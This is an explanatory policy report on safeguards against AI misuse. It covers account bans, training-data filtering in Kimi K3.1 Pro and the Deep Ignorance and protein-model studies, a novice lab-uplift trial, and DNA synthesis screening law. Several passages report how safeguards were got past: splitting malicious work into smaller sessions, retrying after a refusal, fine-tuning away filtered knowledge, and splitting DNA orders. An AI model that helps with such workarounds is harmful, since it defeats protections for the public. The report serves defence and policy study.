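These problems appear throughout the September report. Claude refused nine out of ten openly malicious requests from an Iranian malware developer, but Anthropic found that its safeguards worked less consistently when the developer split the work into smaller sessions. A Chinese app studio used Claude to play over 4,700 fake people on dating apps. It used other companies' models to suggest replies for its human workers and to make the pictures. At least 25,000 people talked to the fake profiles in two weeks. Each conversation looked like ordinary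 role-play, and the fraud was visible only in how the studio used the conversations.

### What the reports leave out

Companies choose which cases to publish. Anthropic says it picked the most notable and novel ones, so readers can't use them to estimate how common misuse is. They can't estimate it from the 832 banned accounts either, because Anthropic doesn't know how many attackers it missed. A higher number next year could mean more hackers or better detection.

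Anthropic also has a commercial interest in looking vigilant, but it does report embarrassing failures, which makes its accounts more credible. In one Chinese surveillance case, Claude refused a request, then complied when the user tried again, and produced advice on controlling ten named citizens. In another, it helped across many sessions and no safeguard stopped it.

Some malicious users may never appear in these reports. Former members of Boko Haram, the Nigerian jihadist group, told Juelich that they began using AI years ago. A company can report such use only if the group used its model and someone noticed.

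A banned user can also switch to an open-weight model. Casper (2025), in *Powerful Open-Weight AI Models*, counted about 7,000 models on the download site Hugging Face that people had retrained to remove their safeguards. Greenblatt accepts that monitoring does nothing about these models, and suggests withholding the weights of dangerous models until other defences are strong enough.

A ban still hinders users if the open model they switch to is worse than the one they lost. For a hacker who needs the newest AI capabilities, the UK AI Security Institute's estimate implies a setback of four to seven months. Someone who writes fake political posts would hardly notice the difference. Some of the users Anthropic banned had already prepared to switch. A Chinese developer of targeting software for electronic warfare, for example, was running a private model alongside Claude.

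### The cost to privacy

To find a pattern over several weeks, a company has to keep people's conversations and sometimes have its staff read them. Greenblatt thinks companies should tell users plainly that requests to powerful models, much like emails to a contractor, aren't private. If staff read 0.1% of requests, a biologist who sends 1,000 a year would have one read on average, and a virologist would have many more.

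Some business customers pay for a service that doesn't retain their data, and a hospital or law firm may have good reasons to want that. The chikungunya platform used such a service to hide what its customers were asking. Anthropic concludes that it can't safely offer help with advanced biology without retaining some data. That seems right for the few models and subjects where a missed attack could kill thousands, but it's a poor reason to store everyone's private conversations about unrelated subjects.

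The September report also shows how much a company can learn about people who never chose its product. Anthropic says the Chinese company Moonshot secretly passed some customers' requests to Claude, while the customers thought they were talking to Moonshot's own model, Kimi. In these requests, Anthropic saw camera footage that a user was analysing to track one person, and working passwords from several Chinese companies. Catching spies may justify looking at such material, but no outside body decides what Anthropic may read or whom it may tell.

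### What would count as failure

In October 2026 the Belfer Center published a pre-mortem, an exercise in which people imagine that a disaster has already happened and work out what led to it. In it, Stephen Casper, Max Kamachee, Jordi Weinstock and Antonia Juelich make nine predictions about the first major terrorist attack that uses AI. An attack counts as major if it kills or seriously injures more than 50 people, or does more than $1 billion in damage. These thresholds come from existing laws on frontier AI. In *Is it already too late to reduce catastrophic AI risk?*, Pazzanese (2026) interviewed Casper about the predictions.

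Casper expects such an attack to involve either an open-weight model or a closed model with poor safeguards. An attack with an open-weight model would show the limits of account monitoring, since there would have been no account to monitor. It would strengthen the case for controlling the release of weights or building better defences outside the model. If the attackers used a poorly protected closed model, the obvious remedy would be to make every company's safeguards as good as those of the better companies.

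An attack through a closed model that its developer monitored closely would be the worst result for monitoring. It would also contradict Casper's prediction, but only if people had agreed beforehand that the safeguards were good, because almost any model used in an attack will look poorly protected afterward. Independent testers could provide a basis for that agreement by publishing ratings of each company's monitoring now, including how many of the testers' own test accounts the company caught.

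## Removing dangerous knowledge before open release: Kimi K3.1 Pro

Answer filters, vetted access and account bans all depend on the AI company running the model on its own computers. With an open-weight model, anyone with enough hardware can run a copy, and the company never sees what they ask it. But before publishing the weights, the company can limit what the model knows by filtering its training data. In autumn 2026 the Chinese company Moonshot AI tried this on Kimi K3.1 Pro, one of the most capable open-weight models so far.

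### Safeguards after a download

A model released with open weights keeps only one of the safeguards in a hosted service like Fable 5, its training to refuse harmful requests. Users can usually undo that training, and it may be weak to begin with. DeepSeek V4-Pro, another Chinese open-weight model, occasionally refused hacking tasks when the UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI) tested it, but the refusals hardly slowed the testers.

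The size of the best open models gives some protection. Moonshot AI's download page, *Kimi-K3.1-Pro*, lists 2.8 trillion parameters. At one byte each, they would fill the memory of 35 AI chips with 80 gigabytes each, and few people own that many chips. Many users will therefore rent access from a hosting company, which could filter requests and ban customers much as Anthropic does. But a malicious user can look for a host without these safeguards, or rent the chips and run the model themselves.

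### How far open models trail the frontier

UK AISI based its estimate of a four-to-seven-month lag in hacking on two kinds of test. Short tasks each test a particular skill, such as analysing a program without its source code, and cyber ranges are simulated company networks that a model has to break into step by step. AISI has since tested Kimi K3.1 Pro on new ranges, and its *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (2026) finds that the lag has broadly held.

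| Open-weight model | Test | Closed model with similar results | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| Models from January to September 2025 | Internal tests | Various | 6 to 10 months |
| DeepSeek V4-Pro | Short tasks | Claude Opus 4.5 | 5 months |
| GLM-5.2 | Short tasks | Claude Opus 4.6 | 4 months |
| GLM-5.2 | Older cyber range | Claude Opus 4.5 | Just under 7 months |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro | Three new cyber ranges | Claude Mythos 5 | 4 to 5 months |

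In the last comparison, Kimi completed the full attack on one network in three of ten attempts and Mythos 5 in two of ten, according to Data Governance Signal's *UK AI Security Institute finds open-weight Kimi K3.1 Pro matches Claude Mythos*. Kimi also succeeded once on a harder version of that network, and neither model completed the hardest range. Ten attempts are too few to show which model is better, but they show that an open-weight model can now sometimes carry out a whole attack on a network with basic defences such as antivirus software. Martin (2026), in *Chinese open-weight AI model matches Anthropic's Mythos at hacking, UK tests find*, reports that each successful attack cost about $42. Kimi refused none of the tasks, and the testers didn't have to modify it.

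In June, Anthropic gave only vetted users access to Mythos 5. By November, anyone could download a model that did about as well on these ranges. Under Anthropic's rule, that availability is a reason to relax Fable 5's hacking filter.

The lag in general ability is harder to measure. In *On Kimi K3*, Zvi Mowshowitz put K3.1 Pro's predecessor at least four months behind the frontier, with a median guess of six. He adds that the lag has shrunk in months but that each month now contains more progress. A constant lag of five months can therefore mean a growing difference in ability, and defenders who prepare for last year's rate of change may be surprised by the next open release.

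Kimi improved very quickly. In July, the *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), a joint British and American evaluation, placed K3 well below the latest frontier models at hacking. Moonshot released K3.1 Pro three months later, after deliberately limiting its hacking skills.

### What Moonshot removed

Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro Tech Blog* describes the new model as a version of K3 with much more post-training. Maier (2026), in *Kimi K3.1 Pro*, explains the part of the post about hacking. Moonshot noticed that the model got steadily better at finding and exploiting software flaws during the extra training. It traced the improvement to security material scattered through the general data used midway through training, and to security exercises in reinforcement learning, the stage in which a model practises tasks and training strengthens whatever worked.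 Moonshot removed both from the training of the version it would publish, but kept the ordinary programming exercises.

It then measured the difference on a test of real, recently disclosed flaws in software such as the Linux kernel. The model gets the source code, the compiled program and a short hint, and has to write an attack that lets it run any code it likes on the target. It passes if it succeeds within three attempts. Constantin (2026), in *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills*, gives the scores:

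| Model | Tasks solved |
|---|---|
| Kimi K3, the predecessor | 33.3% |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro, as released | 81.0% |
| DeepSeek V4.1-Flash, a rival open model | 85.7% |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro, trained without the removals | 90.5% |

The extra training would have raised the score by 57.2 points over K3, but the removals reduced that gain by 9.5 points, or about a sixth. The released model fails on 19% of tasks, twice the unfiltered model's 9.5%, but this difference matters less to an attacker who can choose among many flaws and needs only one to work.

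The effect was probably small because hacking is close to programming. A model that can read a large program, understand why it crashes and repair it has most of the skills it needs to exploit the crash. To remove those skills, Moonshot would have had to remove a lot of ordinary programming, which is one of the main things it sells. Moonshot also made its removals after K3's initial training on general text, so whatever K3 had already learned about security could carry over.

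Nobody outside Moonshot can repeat the test, because the company hasn't made it public. Moonshot also chose the flaws, the hints and the number of attempts. Publishing a comparison with and without the removals was still unusually open, and Maier suggests asking other developers for the same figures. The comparison doesn't cover tamper resistance, which is how hard it is to undo a safeguard once you have the weights. Moonshot hasn't reported how much further training would restore the missing 9.5 points, and no outside group seems to have measured it. The skill first came from fairly ordinary training, so there's little reason to expect that restoring it would be hard.

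Moonshot defends the release by saying that K3.1 Pro remains behind closed models that have been public for at least three months. According to AsiaOne's *Moonshot curbs hacking ability in new Kimi model* (2026), the company aims not to publish weights that would "extend the absolute frontier of cyber capability". But the public versions of the strongest closed models come with filters and account monitoring. A criminal who couldn't get past those safeguards gains a good deal from a slightly weaker model that has none. Moonshot's standard would also let a company publish any frontier capability a few months after it appeared in a public closed model.

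### Deep Ignorance: a language model that never read about bioweapons

Data filtering may work better for biology than for hacking, because more of the danger in biology lies in specialised facts that most users never need. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) tested filtering by training language models from scratch, with and without text on dangerous biology.

They filtered in two stages. First, a program searched every document for words such as "pathogen", using a list that a language model had compiled from about 24,000 papers on the subject. About 92% of the documents contained fewer than two of the words and passed immediately. A small classifier then checked the rest to identify those that were really about the dangerous topics. The classifier used less than 1% as much computing as training the model, so even a developer on a modest budget could afford it.

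The researchers compared a strong filter with a weaker one. In the main training stage, both discarded every document with two or more listed words, which removed 8.4% of the data. In a final, shorter stage on higher-quality text, the strong filter applied the same rule, while the weaker one used the classifier and removed about 5% of documents, roughly half as many. All the models had 6.9 billion parameters and trained on 550 billion tokens, so differences between them should come from the content of the text, not its quantity.

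O'Brien and colleagues measured the effect of filtering with WMDP-Bio, a multiple-choice exam about biology that is close to weapons work but harmless in itself. Filtering lowered the models' scores without any observed loss in unrelated abilities. Even the unfiltered model was below expert level, since the researchers had trained it only until it got about half the questions right, and guessing would get a quarter.

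They then tried to undo the filtering by fine-tuning, which means training a finished model further on a smaller set of data. Earlier safeguards, added after the main training, consistently fail within a few hundred fine-tuning steps, where each step is a small adjustment of the weights. The filtered models substantially resisted up to 10,000 steps and about 305 million tokens of text on dangerous biology, more than ten times as much as the best earlier safeguards withstood.

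Filtering did much less when the researchers gave the model the missing information, for instance through a search tool, because the model could read and use facts it had never learned. A second safeguard, circuit breaking, helped in this case. It trains a model so that its internal processing goes wrong when it handles harmful material. But no combination of safeguards that O'Brien and colleagues tried withstood an attacker who both fine-tuned the model and supplied the facts.

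### Protein models that never saw a virus

*The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models* (Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar experiment on specialised biological models. Several of the researchers work at the UK AI Security Institute. A protein is a chain of amino acids, and a protein language model learns by guessing hidden amino acids from the others in the chain. Biologists use these models to predict the effects of mutations, which helps them design medicines but could also help someone design a more dangerous virus.

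Developers of such models already rely on filtering. The training data for Evo 2, a model of DNA, excludes viruses that infect animals, plants and other complex organisms, and the open version of the protein model ESM3 omits a large set of viral proteins. Nobody had measured how the resources needed to undo this filtering change with a model's size.

Maiwald and colleagues trained models of five sizes, from 8 million to 3 billion parameters, on a public collection of about 50 million protein sequences. At each size, they trained one model on the full collection and the others on filtered versions of it. The narrowest filter removed only proteins from families of viruses that infect humans, about 0.1% of the collection. The broadest removed all viral proteins and anything closely resembling them, nearly 5%.

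The researchers gave the models three tasks: filling in hidden amino acids, ranking mutations by their effect, and predicting which distant parts of a protein touch when it folds. On viral proteins, the filtered models did worse at all three, although the smaller ones were clearly worse only at filling in amino acids. On other proteins, filtering made almost no difference to performance on the first two tasks and slightly improved the largest models' performance on the third.

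The gap between the filtered and unfiltered models on viral proteins grew with model size. Maiwald and colleagues scored the models' mutation rankings by their correlation with laboratory results, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is none. From the smallest model to the largest, the score on viral proteins rose by 0.196 for the unfiltered model but by only 0.071 for the model trained without viral data. On non-viral proteins, the scores rose by 0.232 and 0.231. A larger model makes better use of its training data, so it loses more when some of the data is missing. This is encouraging for filtering because people worry most about the largest models.

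The loss varied widely between virus families. Most of it was on retroviruses, the family that includes HIV, where the unfiltered models had performed best. In the mutation task, retroviruses were the only family for which the researchers could be confident that filtering had any effect. Performance on the family that includes influenza barely fell, perhaps because even the unfiltered model wasn't very good at it. A developer who reported only the average could give a false impression of safety for a particular virus. The scores also don't measure anyone's ability to cause harm, and no benchmark yet converts protein models' scores into an estimate of that ability.

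### What it costs to undo the filter

Maiwald and colleagues then fine-tuned the filtered models on the viral sequences they had removed. They counted a model as recovered when it matched the unfiltered model of the same size. At 3 billion parameters, the slowest recovery took between 14 and 24 exaFLOPs, where one exaFLOP is a billion billion (10¹⁸) arithmetic operations.

To turn this into money, they started from the speed of an Nvidia H100, a common AI chip, which can do up to 989 trillion operations per second. Chips spend much of their time waiting for data, so the researchers assumed that training would use 34% of that speed. In an hour, one chip would then do

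$$989 \times 10^{12} \times 0.34 \times 3600 \approx 1.21 \times 10^{18}$$

operations, or 1.21 exaFLOPs. Dividing 14 and 24 by 1.21 gives roughly 12 and 20 hours on one chip. Renting an H100 costs about $4 an hour, which brings the total to between $47 and $79. (The rounded figures here give $46 at the lower end.) The range is wide because the researchers tested the largest model at only four points during the fine-tuning, and it recovered somewhere between two of them.

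The same conversion shows how the cost rises with size:

| Parameters | Operations (exaFLOPs) | Time on one chip | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| 35 million | Under 0.04 | Under 2 minutes | Under 15 cents |
| 150 million | 0.29–0.44 | 14–22 minutes | $1–1.50 |
| 650 million | 4.1–4.6 | 3.4–3.8 hours | $14–15 |
| 3 billion | 14–24 | 12–20 hours | $47–79 |

Even if chips cost twice as much and ran half as efficiently, the bill for the largest model would still be at most about $320. This estimate leaves out failed attempts, the researchers' time and the work of assembling the data.

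Maiwald and colleagues also estimated the cost of reversing *Deep Ignorance*. One full fine-tuning run would take about 10 hours on a slightly newer chip and cost about $50, at $5 an hour.

Larger models should cost more to restore. If the cost rose in proportion to size, restoring a 3-trillion-parameter model, about the size of Kimi K3.1 Pro, would cost $47,000 to $79,000. That would stop most hobbyists, but not a government or a successful ransomware gang. Nobody has tested this near that size, and a general language model may behave differently from a protein model, so the true figure could easily be ten times higher or lower.

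### Why the best safeguard is still cheap to undo

Training a model to refuse leaves its knowledge in place. O'Brien and colleagues quote an earlier study that describes such training as a thin "wrapper" around abilities the model still has. An attacker only has to undo that training to use them. If developers filter the dangerous knowledge out of the training data, the attacker has to teach it to the model from scratch, which takes much longer.

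But an attacker doesn't have to teach the filtered language model everything. The developer had already paid to train it on 550 billion tokens, from which it learned English, chemistry and ordinary biology. The attack used 305 million tokens, about 1/1,800 as many. So filtering can be many times more durable than any other safeguard for open weights and still cost very little money to reverse.

For weapons knowledge in plain language, the data may be a bigger obstacle than the chips. Protein data is easier to collect, since most viral sequences are in public databases. Someone who could assemble a good enough set of weapons documents would already have much of the information the developer was trying to withhold, and would mainly gain a model that could explain and apply it. That could still help a lot, but the open-book tests showed that the person might get some of the same help just by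 giving the documents to the filtered model.

Controlling the data could therefore make filtering more effective. Maiwald and colleagues found that a filter mostly affected a model's performance on the virus families it removed. If governments restricted access to data on a few especially dangerous viruses, models might stay bad at those viruses without getting worse at the rest. The protection would be incomplete, however, because fine-tuning the largest filtered model on laboratory results for non-viral proteins, which no filter had excluded, brought it 63% of the way back to the unfiltered model's original mutation score on viruses.

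Fine-tuning a large model also takes some expertise, which many people who would like to misuse one don't have. But once one person has restored a filtered model and shared it, others only have to download it. The thousands of retrained models that Casper counted on Hugging Face show how readily people share their work. The need for expertise protects best against dangers that few competent people want to unlock, which probably include bioweapons but certainly don't include hacking.

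A newer technique might apply the same idea better. During training, developers can confine dangerous knowledge to a small part of the model, then cut that part out before release. One training run then produces both an open model without the knowledge and a complete model that the developer can reserve for vetted users. A vaccine researcher who found the open model useless could apply to use the complete one. With ordinary filtering, the developer would have to train a second model to serve that researcher.

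### Whether to publish the weights

People who favour open release point to what users can do with a model they control. A hospital can run it on its own computers without sending patient records to anyone. Researchers can study its internal workings, which they can't do through a company's website. No one can take the model away, so an organisation with its own copy of an open model could have carried on when Anthropic suspended Fable 5 and Mythos 5 in June.

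Openness also helps defenders whom the AI companies leave out. Moonshot argues that public weights let more organisations inspect their own software, including old systems that nobody has reviewed for years. A small security firm that can't meet Anthropic's conditions for Red Team Access can download K3.1 Pro and start work the same day. It may also save money, though attackers can get the same lower prices. In UK AISI's tests, an attempt on a simulated network cost roughly $85 with Claude Opus 4.5 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro, though DeepSeek didn't get as far.

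The main argument for withholding weights is that publication is irreversible. If K3.1 Pro turns out to be more dangerous than Moonshot thought, Moonshot can publish a warning and a better model, but the old copies will still work. By comparison, a developer who wrongly delays a release loses some months of benefit.

This makes testing before publication especially valuable. Moonshot offered K3.1 Pro through its own service on 23 October and promised to release the weights by 4 November, so outsiders had less than two weeks to examine the model while the company could still decide not to release them. AISI published its results on 8 December. Early testing is possible, since the British and American institutes had made a preliminary assessment of K3 before its weights were due. But a few days aren't enough for a developer to retrain a model if the results are bad.

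A developer can answer that withholding one model achieves little when a similar one is already available. By Moonshot's count, DeepSeek V4.1-Flash was already better at writing attacks than the released K3.1 Pro. The argument is sound for any single release that follows a similar one, but each developer can use it in turn. It also doesn't excuse the developer who releases a capability first, as Moonshot did with K3.1 Pro on UK AISI's network attacks.

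How much a delay is worth depends on what defenders do with the time. When the Kimi weights came out in November, open-source maintainers were still working through the backlog from Anthropic's scans. At their earlier rate, they would have fixed around 600 of about 4,500 flaws in another six months. A short delay is therefore useful against hacking but far from sufficient. A permanent ban on open models would take away a tool that many defenders need. Governments may make this decision themselves rather than leave it to developers. In October, China proposed export controls on AI tools for finding software flaws, though it is unclear whether publishing weights would count as an export.

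The case for withholding is stronger for a model with the skills of an expert virologist, which Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang would keep closed on nonproliferation grounds. The human immune system can't be patched like software, and few people outside biology would miss the knowledge. Researchers seem to weigh the danger case by case. O'Brien and colleagues published their models, which were small and not very capable, so that others could study them. Maiwald and colleagues withheld their weights, filtered data and fine-tuning code. Even so, someone who restored a protein model's knowledge of viruses would have only a sequence and would still need to obtain the DNA.

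## Screening DNA orders against AI-assisted biological attacks

A biological attack takes materials, equipment and practical skill as well as information, so some safeguards can be applied outside AI systems. The Frontier Model Forum calls these societal safeguards. One of the most developed in biology is DNA synthesis screening, in which companies that make DNA to order check who is buying it and whether the sequence is dangerous.

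In August 2026, RAND proposed nine measures against AI-enabled biological attacks, including disrupting access to materials. Steph Guerra, the proposal's lead author, told Owens that "most dangerous thresholds have not yet been crossed" (*A roadmap for safeguarding against AI bioweapons*, 2026). How long that remains true depends partly on how much AI helps people with the practical work.

### A laboratory trial with 153 novices

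The best public evidence on whether language models help novices do laboratory biology comes from an experiment in Cambridge, Massachusetts, in the summer of 2025. Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, 2026) recruited 153 people with at most two weeks of hands-on experience in the relevant techniques, and randomly assigned 77 to use language models and the internet and 76 to use the internet alone. For eight weeks, the participants tried to teach themselves the skills needed to build a virus from its genetic sequence. Staff taught them only laboratory safety and how to use language models.

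The five tasks were measuring small volumes of liquid, growing human cells, assembling pieces of DNA, producing a harmless virus and measuring RNA. The main outcome was completing the middle three, which four people with language models (5.2%) and five people without them (6.6%) did.

A difference of one person is weak evidence about whether AI helps. The researchers had planned for success rates of about 40% with AI and 19% without, or roughly 31 and 14 people. The work turned out to be much harder than they expected, so the trial could easily have missed a real effect. If AI had doubled the odds of success, the trial would have had only about a 36% chance of detecting the effect.

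The more detailed results slightly favour AI. In the AI group, 69% succeeded at growing cells, compared with 55% of the others, and they took about six days less. More of the AI group also reached 21 of the 22 intermediate steps tracked. Hong and colleagues combined all the tasks in an analysis they had not planned in advance, and estimated that AI made success at a typical task 1.4 times as likely. The 95% range is 0.74 to 2.62, so AI may have made no difference or even slightly reduced success, but a fivefold improvement is very unlikely for these users and models.

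The models often suggested wrong sequences and reagents for the DNA task, and novices may not have known enough to notice. Both groups rated YouTube as their most helpful resource. Handling cells may be easier to learn from a video than from text.

These results are already old. The participants used models such as Claude Opus 4, Gemini 2.5 and o3, with GPT-5 available for the last two weeks. The researchers had the safety classifiers switched off, so filters like those on Fable 5 did not cause the weak results. Someone with a 2026 model, more practice using it and more than eight weeks might do much better.

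The trial also made the work easier than it would be for a real attacker, yet most participants still failed. Everyone had a fully equipped laboratory and ready-made DNA fragments, and nobody had to carry out the whole process.

### Newer evaluations

AI helps novices far more when the work is done entirely on a computer. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, 2026) reports that novices with language models were 4.16 times as accurate as novices with only the internet. The novices with models also beat experts on three of the four tests that had expert scores. The models often did better alone than when novices used them, so more skilled users could have gotten better results.

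The two studies had different participants and tasks, so 4.16 and 1.4 aren't directly comparable. Still, the gap is consistent with AI supplying knowledge more easily than manual skill.

Companies have since tested much newer models, though mostly without people in a laboratory. SecureBio's *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026) describes OpenAI's latest flagship model as highly capable in biology, but not distinctly more so than earlier models. *Biosecurity Evals in the GPT-6.2 System Card* (Turner, 2026) reports that another outside group used harmless organisms to test how much of a simulated laboratory workflow the model could carry out alone. Nobody seems to have repeated the 2025 trial at a similar size with 2026 models.

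Automation could make the trial less relevant even if people's own skills don't improve. A customer who can send instructions to a robotic laboratory doesn't need to know how to keep cells alive. The Frontier Model Forum lists licences and audits for such laboratories as possible safeguards. Controls on materials matter more as skill becomes less of an obstacle.

### What happens to an order

Suppose a vaccine researcher orders a gene from a dangerous virus. A supplier that screens properly takes four steps:

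1. It checks the customer. The supplier confirms the researcher's identity and that she works for a real institution with a reason to want the gene.
2. It checks the sequence. Software compares the order with lists of sequences of concern, which are stretches of genetic code linked to dangerous pathogens or toxins.
3. A person reviews any match. The reviewer may ask what the gene is for and whether the institution has approved the work.
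4. The supplier ships the order, refuses it or reports it to the authorities, and keeps a record.

*Synthetic nucleic acid screening*, guidance from ASPR in the US health department, also recommends verifying anyone the customer passes the material to. Without that check, a legitimate buyer could pass it to someone the supplier would have refused.

The software examines an order in short overlapping stretches, so that a dangerous part doesn't go unnoticed inside a long harmless one. The 2024 US framework originally set the length at 200 nucleotides, the letters of the genetic code, according to the Center for Health Security. The new US policy sets a minimum of 50. DNA has four letters, so the number of possible 50-letter sequences is

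$$4^{50} \approx 1.3 \times 10^{30}$$

An exact match by chance is practically impossible. False positives occur because harmless organisms share genes with dangerous relatives, and because some genes of a dangerous virus do no harm on their own. The 2024 framework let suppliers exempt listed sequences with no known risk.

A false positive also does less damage in DNA screening than in a chatbot. The supplier can hold the order while someone contacts the customer, and a vaccine researcher can usually show where she works and what she is working on. The delay is still a nuisance, mostly for people who study dangerous pathogens in order to stop them.

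### Proteins redesigned by AI

Comparing DNA orders with known dangerous sequences works less well when AI can produce unfamiliar versions of them. Proteins with quite different sequences can do the same job, and AI design tools can propose many such alternatives. A team led by Microsoft researchers tested whether screening software would recognise these alternatives and published the results in *Science* in October 2025 (Wittmann, Alexanian and colleagues, *Strengthening nucleic acid biosecurity screening against generative protein design tools*).

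Researchers generated more than 75,000 variants of hazardous proteins, according to WBHM's *AI designs for dangerous DNA can slip past biosecurity measures, study shows*. DNA-order screening software caught them inconsistently and missed thousands. Before publishing, the researchers worked with the software's developers on a patch. After the patch, the software flagged an average of about 97% of the variants that seemed most likely to keep their function.

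The researchers used computers to predict whether the proteins would work, but didn't make them. Many of the missed variants might not have worked, so the thousands of misses can't be counted as thousands of usable toxins. For the same reason, the remaining 3% could include a working toxin or none.

Suppliers got the patch before most people knew about the weakness, much as happened with the PHP flaws. A follow-up in June 2026 tested four patched tools on shorter fragments of redesigned proteins. In *The limits of sequence-based biosecurity screening tools*, Horvitz (2026) reports that two of the tools reliably detected fragments as short as 50 nucleotides and that the other two improved after an upgrade. Horvitz still considers it urgent to develop a different kind of screening.

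A screening list can only contain dangers that somebody has recognised. In a comment published by the Science Media Centre, an expert called predicting future synthetic proteins of concern a significant challenge. Bettelheim and Owens (2026) report in *How AI makes biological research more dangerous* that Stanford researchers have already used AI to design a synthetic virus unlike any in nature.

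NTI's *Innovation Enables Responsibility* describes a Google DeepMind prototype that watermarks AI-designed proteins without impairing their function. A DNA supplier could use the watermark to recognise that a design came from a particular tool, but an attacker can choose a tool that doesn't add one.

The safeguards on general AI models also protect the screening system. SecureBio asked an early version of GPT-6.2 Astra for help evading screening. The model rarely refused when OpenAI's separate classifiers were switched off. OpenAI corrected the model's behavior before release, and the updated version refused every request in the test. The versions with full safeguards had refused throughout, but an open-weight model would not have had those safeguards as a backup.

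### Which orders the law covers

Screening began as a voluntary practice. Scientists synthesised poliovirus in 2002, and private organisations developed screening software for gene suppliers in the following years, as Epstein, Williams and Sharkey (2026), in *The Evolution of the United States Nucleic Acid Screening Policies*, recount. In late 2026 none of the three jurisdictions below requires every supplier to screen:

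| Buyer | Rule in late 2026 | Pending |
|---|---|---|
| US, with federal life-science funding | Must use suppliers that screen, under a policy taking full effect in October 2027 | Rules in law, which a new president couldn't simply revise |
| US, without that funding | Voluntary | Bills covering the whole market |
| EU | No EU-wide requirement | The proposed European Biotech Act |
| UK | Voluntary guidance | Work on further policy |

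NTI's *New U.S. DNA screening policy covers federal grantees. What about everyone else?* describes the new policy, which the US government issued on 5 November 2026. Anyone who receives federal life-science funding must buy synthetic DNA and RNA, and machines that make them, from certified suppliers. To be certified, a supplier must verify its customers, screen every order of at least 50 nucleotides with approved software, report flagged orders and keep records for at least eight years. The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) will set the standards and run tests in which people try to get past the software.

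A researcher who breaks the rules can lose their funding immediately and be barred from new funding for up to five years. One researcher's violation can also count against the whole institution, which gives universities a strong reason to check purchases. Their biosafety officers will do much of that work. The Stanford bioengineer Drew Endy warns in *美国出台监管合成DNA的新规定* (Wang, 2026), a Chinese report on the policy, that NIST has a lot to do in a short time and no guarantee of enough money.

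A company with only private funding can still buy from any supplier. Suppliers that serve both publicly and privately funded customers may decide to screen all of them, but those with only privately funded customers save money by not screening. Suppliers that screen therefore have a commercial interest in making screening compulsory, and major US suppliers have endorsed legislation that would cover the entire market. Researchers and former White House officials also called for market-wide legislation in an open letter published in June in GEN (2026), a biotechnology magazine.

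Congress is considering several bills. Senators Tom Cotton, a Republican, and Amy Klobuchar, a Democrat, introduced the *Biosecurity Modernization and Innovation Act of 2026* in January. It would have the Commerce Department write binding rules for suppliers. PolicyRisk's summary lists audits and fines of up to $500,000 for individuals and $750,000 for organisations. A House bill, *H.R. 10197* (2026), has been in committee since August. AEI's *Why universal gene synthesis screening protects American biotech* describes two others, one directing NIST to write technical standards and one making screening mandatory. NTI wants Congress to combine the strengths of the Cotton bill and H.R. 10197 in one law early in the term that begins in January 2027.

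The EU's proposed Biotech Act would introduce common rules, including screening and reporting duties for certain high-risk products and for DNA-making machines, according to White & Case's *EU Biotech Act*. Full negotiations between the EU's institutions had not begun by mid-2026, according to *Bridging the gap*, by the law firm Arthur Cox. Until the institutions agree on a law, European suppliers face different national rules or none.

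The UK government published screening guidance in 2024, but it is voluntary for suppliers and customers, and there seems to be no general legal duty yet. Hopkins (2026), in *Nucleic acid synthesis screening at an inflection point*, lists the UK, the EU and New Zealand among those developing policies alongside the US. Hopkins expects American rules to have some effect abroad, because foreign suppliers would have to meet them to sell to American customers.

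### Suppliers that don't screen

Voluntary screening is least effective against the most dangerous buyers. *Our work to secure the bioscience supply chain* (Monrad, Schmitt and Alexanian, 2026) describes the 2030 goals of Sentinel Bio, a biosecurity funder. Sentinel Bio wants more than 80% of suppliers to screen both orders and customers, and 90% to recognise dangerous sequences in realistic tests.

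Suppose that 80% of suppliers screen, and that nine out of ten of those recognise a particular dangerous order. For a buyer who picks a supplier at random, the chance of detection is

$$0.8 \times 0.9 = 72\%$$

A buyer who knows which suppliers don't screen orders can avoid screening by ordering from them. Monrad and colleagues therefore also want policies and disclosures to leave attackers unsure which suppliers might let an order through. This uncertainty is hard to combine with certification, because honest researchers need to know which suppliers are certified.

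Even careful suppliers see only their own orders. Kevin Esvelt, a biologist at MIT, points out in Wang's report that a buyer could split an order among several companies, and that the new policy doesn't cover fragments below 50 nucleotides. The Cotton bill would require suppliers to support a way of detecting split orders without revealing customers' confidential research. Monrad and colleagues agree that checking gene-length orders is no longer enough, because techniques for assembling DNA from short pieces have improved.

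### Machines in the buyer's own laboratory

A benchtop synthesiser makes DNA in the customer's laboratory, so no DNA company sees the order or can screen it. The new US policy requires machines bought with federal life-science funding to block any job that approved software hasn't authorised, with limited exceptions for offline use.

The rule applies to new benchtop synthesisers. Laboratories already own many older ones, and the policy only encourages manufacturers to buy them back or offer a trade-in. Gigi Gronvall of Johns Hopkins considers these machines a continuing risk. Monrad and colleagues say that, as far as they can tell, nobody works full-time on securing benchtop synthesisers.

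A controlled machine may need a network connection, and an honest laboratory may have to let outside software examine a design that it wants to keep secret. Exempting private companies avoids these disadvantages but leaves their machines outside the rule.

### When an AI safeguard has already failed

Screening is most useful when an attacker's AI model has no working safeguards, as can happen with an open-weight model. If the attacker orders a dangerous sequence from a supplier that screens, the supplier can still refuse. The police can also get a name and a delivery address from the order, which is often more than an AI company has.

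The two kinds of safeguard multiply if they fail independently. Suppose an AI company's safeguards miss 8% of attackers and DNA screening misses 28%, the remainder from the 72% above. Both would miss only

$$0.08 \times 0.28 \approx 2.2\%$$

In this invented example, screening still stops 72% of dangerous orders if the AI safeguards fail completely. But an unguarded model might also help the attacker get past screening. If its help doubled the share of dangerous orders that pass, screening would stop only 44%. Anyone who cites screening as a reason to allow more capable AI therefore has to keep testing it against that AI. Monrad and colleagues already think AI agents may make many current screening procedures inadequate without further patches, and they are prepared to give screening a lower priority if it stops working well enough.

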